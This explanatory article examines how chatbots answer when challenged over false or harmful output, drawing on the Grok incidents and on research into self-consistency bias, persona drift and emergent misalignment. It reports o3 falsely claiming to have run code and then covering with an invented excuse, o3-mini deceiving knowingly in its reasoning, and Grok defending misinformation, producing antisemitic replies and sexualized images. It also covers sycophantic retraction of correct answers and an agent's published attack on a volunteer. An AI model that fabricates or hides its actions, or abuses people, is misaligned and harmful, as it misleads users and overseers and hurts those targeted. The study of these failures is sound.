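# How an AI should respond when the public confronts it about its own harmful output

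## What happens when a chatbot is challenged about something it said

A challenge is a message telling a chatbot, or another AI system that writes text, that something it produced was wrong or harmful. The system may have invented a source, abused a stranger, given dangerous advice or made an indecent picture of a real person. Many challenges are short and private ("are you sure?"), but others are public. On X, anyone can question Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, by tagging its account, and the answer appears publicly in the thread. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025. They also sorted by purpose 41,735 exchanges from August to November 2025. About 13.5% contained a debate with the chatbot and 7.9% contained criticism of its behaviour; some contained both.

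A chatbot challenged about an earlier output can respond wrongly in two opposite ways. It can double down, defending the output after someone has shown good grounds for withdrawing it. Or it can disown an output that was right, often through sycophancy, a model's tendency to write what the user seems to want, whether or not it is true. Whether a reply makes either mistake depends on facts about the original output, and the model may have little of the relevant evidence when it answers.

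### How a model writes a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes by predicting the next word of a text, adding that word and predicting again. The predictions depend partly on the model's weights, which are numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that don't change during a conversation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term "parametric memory" for the knowledge a model can draw from its weights alone. The predictions also depend on the context window, the text a model can read when it writes a reply. Anthropic compares the context window to working memory in its documentation.

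Several parties contribute to the context window. An explainer from the University of New Mexico lists its usual contents as a system prompt, stored memories, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and the user's latest message. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the developer or from the operator, the person or firm that deploys the model for a particular use. Grok's developer publishes the chatbot's prompts on a page now named SpaceXAI. In July 2025 Grok's prompt included the line "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". According to a company statement reproduced by Willison (2025), this line and two others had led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. Other users' earlier posts in the thread were also in the window and shaped the reply.

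When a user objects to an answer, the software adds the objection to the text, and the model reads the whole context window, including its earlier answer, and writes what comes next. No separate step establishes whether that answer was right. The model checks it only if it works through the problem again before replying or runs a tool such as a web search, and it may do neither.

A chatbot normally cannot access earlier conversations unless a memory feature carries them over, but it will often accept responsibility for what it is told it said in them. In an example from the blog AI Weirdness, ChatGPT apologized when asked about an invented discussion from the month before, in which it had supposedly urged a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive.

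An angry challenge may change the character, or persona, that a chatbot presents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Instructions and conversation can still shift that character. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) examined 366 replies by Grok that software had flagged as toxic, in a collection of 1.1 million posts. Users had mostly obtained these replies by asking for a foul-mouthed character or by swearing at the chatbot, which sometimes answered in similar language.

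### Three settings

The simplest case is a private chat in which the bad output is still on the screen. The model can usually read that output too, except in some very long chats, where the interface drops the oldest text once the context window is full. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes a clip in which a man who goes by "Husk" asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". It answered three, spelled the word out correctly, and kept to three through repeated corrections. The chat contained everything needed to settle the count, but not all the other relevant facts. The chatbot had presented itself as running on GPT-6, and an OpenAI employee later explained that the voice mode ran on an older model, which could have passed the question to a stronger one but had not. Normally only the user reads a private reply, though Husk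 was filming this one.

In a public thread, by contrast, a chatbot may be challenged in a new session about something it posted in an earlier one. In August 2025, Grok said a photograph of an emaciated girl was taken in Yemen in 2018. The photograph was actually taken in Gaza City in August 2025 and showed Mariam Dawwas, aged nine. When users objected, Al-Monitor (2025) reported, Grok replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." It eventually acknowledged the error, but gave the Yemen answer again the next day. AAP's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* documents the same sequence for another Gaza photograph, in which Grok corrected itself on 28 July 2025 and repeated the false claim on 29 July.

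The correction probably did not carry over to the next session because it changed no weights and left no memory. The next session had only the posts in its context window and any search results. Those results can help. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that several chatbots corrected their answers after it had published fact checks on the claims. However, two Gemini models stayed wrong about one set of AI-generated images, and Grok fixed one error about Zohran Mamdani but added another by saying he was not the mayor of New York. The readers of a public reply include the challenger, the other people in the thread, and anyone who finds it later.

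The remaining setting involves an agent, a model running inside software that lets it act over many steps, for example by browsing, writing code or publishing. Some agents post under their own accounts and keep notes in files, which the software loads into the window when a new session starts. In February 2026, one such agent published an attack on a volunteer at the software project matplotlib who had rejected its code. An agent challenged about an old article can read the challenge, its notes and any page it opens, including the article, but it can read only what its notes preserved of the session that produced the article. Mistakes in the notes return in every new session, but so do corrections. Grok had no such notes to help it in the Gaza cases. The agent's reply goes to everyone who follows the account and to the people the article was about, possibly before the operator has looked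 at it.

### The possible replies

A model can respond to a challenge in roughly seven ways. It can defend the output by repeating it, as ChatGPT did with its three e's, or justify it with reasons, as Grok tried to by appealing to verified sources. It can qualify the output by softening the claim but keeping its core. It can retract the output by stating clearly that it no longer stands and what replaces it. Grok's post of 28 July meets that standard because it gave the photographer, the place and the date. The model can also apologise, or explain how the output came about. When users pressed Grok about a reply that had cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, it blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to The Week's *What Elon Musk's Grok AI controversy reveals about chatbots*. Finally, the model can refer the matter to the developer or operator, who may hold records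 of what happened and can change the system.

A single reply can contain several of these. In April 2024 Meta's chatbot told a New York parents' group on Facebook that it had a disabled, academically gifted child. According to the German broadcaster DW, it later apologised and withdrew the story at the same time. A chatbot can also apologise without retracting anything. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, put 2,310 scripted challenges to each of 14 models and coded every reply on four scales: what happened to the claim, whose authority the reply relied on, how it treated the user, and what support it offered. Scores for treatment of the user varied almost independently of the other three. For example, a model can apologise for saying that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and repeat that answer in the same sentence.

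On the scale for the claim itself, the models kept 65% of their original claims, softened 18.4%, dropped 15.1% and replaced 1.5%. Dropping a claim without replacing it is an incomplete retraction because it leaves the reader with no answer. These figures are weak evidence of whether the models behaved well, because the researchers challenged them whether or not the original answer was correct.

### Bad output, good output, and the two errors

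Whether a reply is right depends on how two things line up: whether the output was bad, and whether the model withdraws it.

| | The model keeps the output | The model withdraws the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The output was bad** | Error: the falsehood or insult stands, with a second endorsement. This is doubling down if the challenger gave good grounds. | Correct: readers learn what no longer stands and what replaces it. |
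| **The output was good** | Correct: the objection fails, and readers keep a sound answer. | Error: readers lose a sound answer, and may take a false one in its place. |

Under a post containing a photograph from Gaza, DW found many users repeating Grok's false answer that it came from Yemen, and so dismissing real evidence of hunger. When a chatbot's output is abusive, its reply to a challenge can do more damage than the original remark. In July 2025 Grok made an insinuating remark about the surname "Steinberg". When users asked what it meant, Grok responded with a series of offensive stereotypes about Jews, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

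The bottom-right error attracts less attention because the reply looks gracious. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) describes an experiment from a report by UNESCO and University College London. The researchers got correct answers about climate from fifteen models, then disputed those answers. Under repeated pressure, every model accepted at least one of the user's false statements, though not on every question. Someone who tested a true belief by arguing against it with a chatbot could end up misinformed.

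A little arithmetic shows why neither "always retract" nor "never retract" can work as a rule. Let p be the probability that the output was bad, given everything in the window, including the challenge. Let K be the cost of keeping a bad output and W the cost of withdrawing a good one. Withdrawing is the better choice when

p × K > (1 − p) × W, that is, when p > W / (K + W).

Suppose keeping a bad answer is four times as bad as withdrawing a good one. The chatbot should then withdraw an answer when the chance that it is bad exceeds 20%. On the factual questions in their test, Alnasser and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the models' first answers were correct, so an answer challenged at random would be wrong about 4% of the time. Real users do not object at random. If they were five times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one (an invented figure), the chance that a challenged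 answer was wrong would rise to about 17%, still just below the threshold. A bare "no, you're wrong" would therefore not justify a retraction, and saying it a third time would add almost no evidence, whereas pointing out the four e's in "seventeen" would raise the chance to nearly 100%.

The threshold also depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. For instructions that could injure someone, K is very large, so modest doubt is enough to withdraw them. The reverse is true of correct advice to go to hospital, because withdrawing it could cause an injury. Many outputs are partly right, a case the table leaves out, and the best reply then is to retract the wrong sentence and keep the rest.

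A chatbot that always retracts when someone objects, or never retracts, also responds the same way whether its original statement was right or wrong. Readers therefore can't use its response to judge the statement.

### What a public setting adds

A typical public reply reaches few people. Mei and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, whereas the posts that opened the conversations had a median of 39,304. Replies reach a large audience because there are many of them and because users share individual answers elsewhere as evidence, as they did with the Gaza photographs. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of requests to Grok to check whether something was true, recovered 36,053 replies from a 10% sample covering January and February 2026, which implies some 360,000 answered requests in two months. Speed also helps the chatbot's version become accepted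 before a correction appears. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found that Grok answered within a median of 2.68 minutes, while a correction from Community Notes, X's volunteer fact-checking system, took a median of 21 hours after the original post to become visible.

Public replies also last, and they can get back into the system that produced them. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" during the July 2025 episode. Later that month, users who asked a newer version for its surname sometimes got an objectionable answer. Deleting the original posts would not have prevented this. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison, the model had no surname, so it searched the web for one and found the meme about those posts.

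Someone who challenges a chatbot in public may want an admission or an outburst to quote rather than a correction. Migliarini and colleagues point out that people on social media argue in front of an audience and often bring in Grok to arbitrate political disputes. Journalists also want such quotations. In January 2026 several outlets headlined a Grok "apology" that a user had asked it to write, as Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) complained. Readers can also be unsure whether the chatbot or its developer is speaking. In July 2025 the Grok account apologised for "horrific behavior" in posts that appear to have been an official statement from xAI, according to Ha (2025) in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*, although the chatbot's own output came from the same account.

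Finally, the people with the most at stake are often absent from the conversation. Around the end of 2025, Grok was altering other people's photographs on request to undress the women and children in them, and posting the results publicly. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, reports that the nonprofit AI Forensics examined 20,000 of Grok's images from one week and judged that 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. If a user challenged Grok about the pictures, its reply went to that user and the thread, so the people in the photographs, who had not written to the chatbot, might never learn of it.

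## Why models defend what they have already said

ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly and still maintained that the word had three e's. Part of the explanation is that a language model predicts its next answer from text that includes its earlier one, which can lead it to repeat a mistake. Training can strengthen or weaken this tendency. In some cases, a model may also be covering up something it had recognised as false in its private reasoning. Most public incidents do not provide enough evidence to tell which of these explanations applies.

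### How an earlier answer affects the next one

The units that a model predicts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one of them from

p(next token | everything so far).

"Everything so far" includes the tokens the model has already written. The model cannot erase a token, so the rest of the reply has to follow from whichever tokens the software sampled.

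Suppose a model that is unreliable at counting letters gives "four" a 60% chance and "three" a 40% chance as the number of e's in "seventeen" (the numbers in this example are invented). The software randomly picks "three", and the user asks, "Are you sure?" The model is now predicting what comes next in a conversation where the same speaker has already answered "three". In most of the text it learned from, people who have given an answer stand by it. If the earlier "three" makes another "three" ten times as likely relative to "four", the odds go from 40:60 to 400:60, and the chance of "three" rises from 40% to 87%. If the model then repeats "three" and that doubles the odds, the chance reaches 93%.

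The model has learned nothing about spelling since its first answer. It drew that answer from its own uncertain prediction, so it is in effect counting the same evidence twice when the answer makes it more confident.

If the user asks for a reason instead, the model has to continue a text that already contains "three". Writers usually follow a claim with support for it, so a plausible reason is a more likely continuation than an admission of error. The model can therefore end up justifying a slip. Other text in the context window can make an admission more likely. People do sometimes back down when someone contradicts them, and a word spelled out letter by letter ought to make "four" much more likely. In the voice-mode conversation, the spelling evidently did not make "four" likely enough to change the model's answer.

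Muru Zhang and colleagues described the effect in 2023, in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain number was prime. The models usually gave their answer in the first word, before any reasoning, and when it was wrong they often invented facts to support it, such as factors that the number did not have. When the researchers showed the models these invented facts separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Those percentages are out of date, since many newer models reason at length before they answer. But a model's answer is still in its context window when the next message arrives.

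It also matters whether the mistake appears as the model's own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in a user's message or at the start of the model's reply, and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. The measure was

blind spot = 1 − (success after the model's "own" error) / (success after the user's error).

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower for its own errors. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%. The models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they left uncorrected.

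Nobody objected to the errors in this experiment, so it measured whether models correct themselves unprompted. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3%. A user's objection may have a similar effect, although Tsui did not test that. The results were also much less dramatic for mistakes that models had made naturally. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these when they appeared in a user's message. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest.

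Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples developers use to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In several common collections, the median example contained no words like "wait" or "however". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. The blind spot therefore depends partly on whether the training examples show people or models changing course, rather than being a fixed property of next-word prediction.

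### Showing and hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested more directly what happens when a model can see its own answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second message then gave advice that the researchers had written but attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. In half of the trials, Gemma could see its first answer when it made its final choice. In the other half, the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

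Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they remember what they have just said. The researchers could record the model's first answer and its confidence, then have it choose again without access to either. They measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the two options, adjusted to match how often it was right.

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. The gap was wider when the advice contradicted the first answer, with rates of 85.0% and 39.2%. When the first answer was visible and Gemma received no advice, it never changed its answer. Its confidence should also have stayed the same, since it had no new information, but ended up 0.21 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers call this a choice-supportive bias.

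The same model also overreacted to criticism. Take an answer in which it has 80% confidence, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time and disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the original answer is correct should fall to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63.

In this example, a good reasoner would become less confident but keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. A shift that large would lower its confidence here to about 0.37, and it would switch. Advice that agreed with it moved its confidence only 1.095 times as far as it should have. Even opposing advice with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss on a two-way question, made Gemma switch more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

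The two biases partly cancel. When Gemma could see its answer and the advice contradicted it, its final confidence was on average only 0.086 too high, compared with 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden. But the biases offset each other only on average. The same model can keep a wrong answer in one conversation and give up a correct one in another, depending on how confident it was at first and how much weight it gives the challenger's message.

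Kumaran and colleagues ruled out simple copying as the cause of the choice-supportive bias. They asked a model which of two numbers was even, then showed it a wrong answer as if it were its own. The model changed that answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer. It still kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time, on a task it could do almost perfectly. The researchers also tested whether the bias arises because text in the context window outweighs knowledge from the weights, by asking about invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt. The bias persisted, and the model changed 17.2% of its answers when they were visible and 33.2% when they were hidden.

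The bias disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. The rates of change were then 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers conclude that the bias arises from a drive for self-consistency, but a pattern learned from ordinary writing could also explain it. People repeat their own claims far more often than they adopt a stranger's. A model that had learned this pattern would also stick to an answer labelled as its own and reassess one labelled as another model's.

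This matters in public threads, where a chatbot may encounter its earlier post in a new session. If the software presents the post as the model's own previous turn, the bias should apply. If the post appears as one of many from named accounts, the model might reconsider it as it would anyone else's. Kumaran and colleagues did not test that arrangement. Their questions were multiple choice, and the advice was polite and came from a supposed machine, not an irritated person. They also found the choice-supportive bias in OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Kumaran, Fleming and Markeeva's 2026 version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* reports both biases across several models, in reasoning tasks as well as factual ones. But the models in the 2025 experiments are now old, and the effect sizes may well differ in current ones.

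### Is there something like cognitive dissonance?

Cognitive dissonance theory is a well-known psychological explanation of why people defend what they have done. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when their views and actions conflict, and one way to relieve the discomfort is to change their views. In a standard experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion, and researchers then measure whether the opinion has changed. On the classic account, it changes more when people think they chose to write the essay.

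*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about a statistical distribution, and then rated Putin on four seven-point questions. Its instructions were to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge of Putin and the world. In 150 trials, its ratings averaged 1.04 standard deviations above the overall mean after a favourable essay and 1.03 below it after a hostile one. After the statistics essay, they were almost exactly at the mean.

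A second experiment, with 900 trials, compared essays that GPT-4o was told to write with essays it had nominally chosen to write. The favourable essay raised ratings to 1.24 with a choice and 0.85 without one. For the hostile essay, the figures were −1.08 and −0.91, a much smaller difference that was not statistically significant when the researchers used only the model's numerical ratings. The effect of choice remained when the researchers adjusted for essay quality, as rated by a Claude model.

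Lehr and colleagues accept that the context window could explain much of this, since praise for Putin makes further praise more likely. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), Lehr argues that this cannot explain why the effects were much larger when the model was given an apparent choice. The researchers interpret those larger effects as signs of a functional counterpart of a human self, meaning that the model behaves in some respects as if it had a self, but they do not claim that it is conscious.

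Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first experiment in three forms. In all three, the ratings moved towards the essay's position, whether GPT-4o had written the essay or the researchers had supplied it in the user's message. Cummins and colleagues also object to treating the context window's influence as one possible explanation among several, because every effect in a language model, including any effect of choice, works through the context window. Small changes of wording often alter a model's output considerably, and nobody treats those effects as evidence that the model has a self.

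The critique by Cummins and colleagues is convincing about the essays but doesn't explain the effect of choice, because they repeated only the experiment that did not vary choice. *Reply to Cummins et al* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) rejects the charge that the original team had treated the model as a person, and offers new data against the critique. It would help to know whether changes in wording unrelated to freedom shift the ratings as much.

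A replication of the human experiment across many laboratories also complicates the comparison to people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that students who argued for a tuition increase moved towards that view, but that those given a choice moved no more than those without one. GPT-4o showed an effect of choice that textbooks attribute to people but that people did not show in this replication. One possible reason is that the textbooks were in its training data.

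*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows how much a model's answers can change when the prompt names the experiment. In a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, models saw several scripted participants give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed them when the prompt presented the exercise as a routine task, but it followed them in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the Asch experiment, sometimes after stating the correct length. Two of Meta's Llama models almost never followed them under either prompt. Lehr and colleagues did not name their experiment, but the phrase "freely choose" is a standard part of it, and GPT-4o may have recognized the experiment from that phrase alone.

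Bose also tested gpt-oss-120B for the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a failing project because they have already invested in it, and did not find it. If models had a general need to justify past commitments, we would expect them to show this effect too. However, *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, 2025) reports that agents favour their earlier choices more when the set-up presents them as being in control, although the bias may be weaker in larger models. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025), which tested five models, lists hedging, over-justification and sudden shifts of position as possible signs of dissonance in what models write, but ordinary next-word prediction can produce all of these.

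GPT-4o had explicit instructions to disregard the essay it had written, but the essay still changed its ratings substantially. For someone challenging a chatbot, telling the model to set aside its earlier answer is therefore a poor substitute for removing that answer from the context window.

### Defending events that never happened

The errors discussed so far were mostly wrong answers to questions. Models have also defended false accounts of the world around them and of their own actions.

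An early public case came in February 2023, when a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where to see *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had opened two months earlier. Bing replied that the film was not out yet, insisted that the year was 2022, called the user rude for disagreeing and suggested that the user apologize. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a similar argument with Google's Gemini 3, which maintained that the year was 2024. When Karpathy offered news articles and images as proof, the model called them fabricated and, in his words, "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it", according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*.

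Consistency with its own earlier replies probably made Gemini harder to persuade, but it had another reason to assume at first that it was 2024. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that its training data ended in that year and that it initially had no internet connection. The assumption was still a bad one, because people always use a model after its training data ends, often by a year or more. Once Gemini could look up current information, it accepted the date and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as reporting "a massive case of temporal shock". Karpathy had already given it articles with much the same information, but the search results may have persuaded it because they came from a tool and not from the person it had accused of trickery.

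Gemini could not see a calendar, but a model that claims to have done something is describing its own conduct. In April 2025 the research group Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model could not run code in these conversations, but it frequently claimed to have done so. Asked for a large prime number, it gave one and claimed to have generated and tested it with a Python program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a mistake in copying the result and did not mention that it had never run a program. In another conversation it claimed to have done its calculations on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

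Complaints continued after o3's release. Zvi collected several in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, including one from the forecaster Peter Wildeford that the model tried to slip fabricated information into email drafts. These reports show that the behaviour persisted in the public version, but not how common it was.

Transluce proposed several causes. If developers reward a model for correct final answers, it gets no reward for admitting that it cannot do a task, but a confident guess is sometimes rewarded. A model that often had a code tool during training may also keep describing its use of one when it has none. The most interesting suggestion is that o3 could not see its earlier reasoning when it was questioned. o3 is a reasoning model, so it writes a long private chain of thought before each reply, as OpenAI's *o1 system card* describes for an earlier model of the same family. According to Transluce,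 the software discarded this chain of thought between turns. When the user asked where the prime number had come from, o3 could read its claim about a Python program but not the reasoning that led to it. Its story about a copying mistake was then a natural continuation of the conversation, and possibly not a lie to hide information it still had.

That would not excuse the original claim, and it does not cover cases where the reasoning itself shows the falsehood. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini for the output of a piece of code and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written, which it could not do. They report that such requests frequently led to intentional deception in the chain of thought, with the model aware that it had not done what it then claimed. They suggest that OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules could predictably produce this behavior,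 though they also list other hypotheses.

Measurements from 2026 show that models differ widely in how readily they abandon a claim when challenged. In the scripted challenges by Alnasser and colleagues, GPT-5.2 abandoned its original claim in 0.8% of replies and the small model DeepSeek 7B in 40%. More capable models were not consistently firmer than weaker ones. Models from Chinese developers kept their claims in 76% of replies and those from American developers in 58%. These figures do not show how often models defend false claims. To measure that, researchers would have to start from answers they know to be wrong and give the models good evidence against them.

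### Telling the explanations apart

Three explanations have come up for why a model defends a bad output. The first is statistical consistency, meaning that the earlier claim makes supporting text more probable. The second is that training rewarded sounding right. It favoured confident, complete answers that graders could not check, so the model produces them whether or not they are true. The third is concealment, in which the model's reasoning represents what really happened but its reply misstates it to avoid discovery. These explanations predict different results when researchers change only one feature of a dispute.

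| | Remove the earlier claim from the window | Test the model before reward training | Read the reasoning behind the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Statistical consistency** | The defence mostly disappears | The defence is already present | The reasoning takes the earlier claim as true |
| **Rewards for sounding right** | The model makes similar false claims afresh | The defence is weaker or absent | The reasoning looks for a convincing answer, with little checking |
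| **Concealment** | The model still misstates what happened if it has another record of it | Uncertain, since training might create the motive or only the skill | The reasoning states the truth and the reply contradicts it |

The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues amount to the test in the first column. For simple factual questions, they favour statistical consistency as the explanation, but they don't rule out a role for reward training. A raw text predictor has no turns of its own to be consistent with until developers teach it the format of a conversation, and Tsui's work suggests that the examples they use to teach it affect how often it corrects itself. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences caused the overreaction to opposing advice, and they propose testing models without that training.

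Comparing o3 before and after reward training would be especially informative about its invented programs, but only OpenAI can do this because it has not released the intermediate versions. Outsiders can make a cruder comparison between families of models. Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models claimed more often than its GPT models to have used tools they lacked. This suggests that something in how OpenAI trained the reasoning models contributed to the false claims, although the two families also differ in other ways.

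Concealment is the hardest explanation to establish. A chain of thought that states the truth just before a false reply is strong evidence for it, but the absence of such a statement proves little, since a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. One could instead give the model an unambiguous record, such as a log showing that no code ran, and vary whether the user appears to have seen it. A model that is merely continuing its earlier account should correct itself about equally often in both cases, because the log is in its context window either way. If it admits the truth mainly when the user already has the log, that looks much more like concealment. Even this result would not be conclusive, because a model trained to please might confess simply because a user who has the log plainly expects it to.

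The explanations can also apply to different moments in the same conversation. In the prime number case, rewards for complete-looking answers may have produced the claim about a Python program, and consistency with that claim may have produced the story about a copying mistake. If so, removing the claim from the context window would prevent only the second falsehood.

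## How a model's persona affects whether it backs down

An earlier answer makes a chatbot likely to repeat it, and also indicates what kind of speaker would write it. People who read a transcript in which a speaker has just insulted a stranger will expect that speaker to take criticism badly, whatever the subject. Language models learn to predict text by many such speakers, and the same patterns affect how they continue their own conversations. Whether a chatbot backs down therefore depends partly on the character implied by the text in its context window.

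### Where a persona comes from

Training gives a model its default character. The operator can adjust it through a system prompt or, for an agent, a persona file, and the conversation can shift it again.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles and recorded its activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. They then averaged the activations for each role to place it in a space of possible characters. In all three models, the roles differed most along a direction that ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to consultants, reviewers and analysts. The default assistant was close to the consultants' end.

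The researchers then took two models without assistant training and pushed their activations towards the assistant's end. The models more often completed "My job is to" with the work of therapists and consultants. This supports Marks and colleagues' view that assistant training mostly selects and refines a character the model could already write.

### Bad output as evidence about the speaker

Marks and colleagues suggest asking of any training example what sort of character would give this answer to this question. The same question applies to a reply already in the context window, and Bayes' rule shows how much difference one reply could make. Suppose a model's predictions are a mixture of two characters, one careful and one combative. Then

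odds of careful after the reply = odds before × P(reply if careful) / P(reply if combative).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds start at 99 to 1 that a model is playing a careful character rather than a combative one. The careful character would write a certain insult 0.5% of the time and the combative one 50% of the time, so once the insult appears in the conversation, the odds are about even. If the careful character withdraws an insult in 90% of cases when challenged and the combative one in 5%, the insult has lowered the chance of a withdrawal from 89% to 47%.

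The model's reply to the challenge also becomes evidence of which character it is playing. Withdrawing the output raises the probability of the careful character to about 95%, while defending it lowers that probability to about 9%. Two conversations that begin with the same insult can therefore go in opposite directions if the model, by chance, samples different replies to the first objection.

Real models don't do this calculation explicitly, and they have far more than two characters available. But if this account is right, bad output on one subject should affect behaviour on others, which we wouldn't expect from simple repetition.

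Experiments on training support this. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer starts behaving badly in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers that contained bad advice on one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. They then gave it 44 prompts on other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

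To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and strengthened each one. The feature that most controlled the bad behaviour, which they named "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained versions suppressed them. The training seems to have made an existing type of character more likely. In a related experiment, the researchers rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, and the models sometimes named such a character in their private reasoning, for instance a "bad boy persona".

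Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on those human-written documents did not reliably make models misbehave, but training on machine-written questions and answers with the same content did. One explanation is that a villainous answer in the assistant's place is evidence about the assistant, while a story about a villain is evidence only that villains exist, but the machine-written text may also have differed in other ways.

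None of these experiments measured retraction. The closest result is from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which trained three small models to adopt 11 different characters, including a saboteur that disguises harmful advice as help. To measure each model's preferences, the researchers told it to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and another model judged which it had picked. After training, the saboteurs chose to be argumentative more often and remorseful less often. If that pattern holds more widely, the characters most likely to produce harmful output are also among the least likely to withdraw it.

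The reason for a bad output also matters. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code in each training example, training on that code no longer makes the model misbehave generally. Marks and colleagues explain that writing bad code on request is consistent with being helpful, so it is weak evidence of malice. By the same reasoning, an insult a user requested as part of a game should affect the rest of a conversation less than one a chatbot produced unprompted.

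This assumes that a conversation can affect the character the way training does. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and others in which system prompts, examples in a conversation and training data all affected the same internal representations of traits such as "evil" and "sycophancy". They also warn that the evidence may be lopsided, because researchers may find it easier to interpret features a model carried over from ordinary text than features it acquired later.

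### Drift during a conversation

Lu and colleagues also tracked the default character over whole conversations, with other models playing the users. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The three models stayed near the assistant's end of the axis in coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it when the user talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

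The latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest user message than on the model's previous position. One bad reply may therefore have a less lasting effect than it did in the calculation above, and a calm, specific message may bring a model most of the way back.

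How people phrase a challenge may therefore matter. One message that moved models away from the assistant persona accused the model of "still hedging" and of performing a routine about its training. Requests for a limited piece of work kept models in that persona. Asking which sentence was wrong and what the correct figure is would be a limited request of this kind, whereas demanding that the chatbot drop the act and reveal why it really lied is more like the accusation. This is an inference from similar cases, since Lu and colleagues did not test challenges to mistakes.

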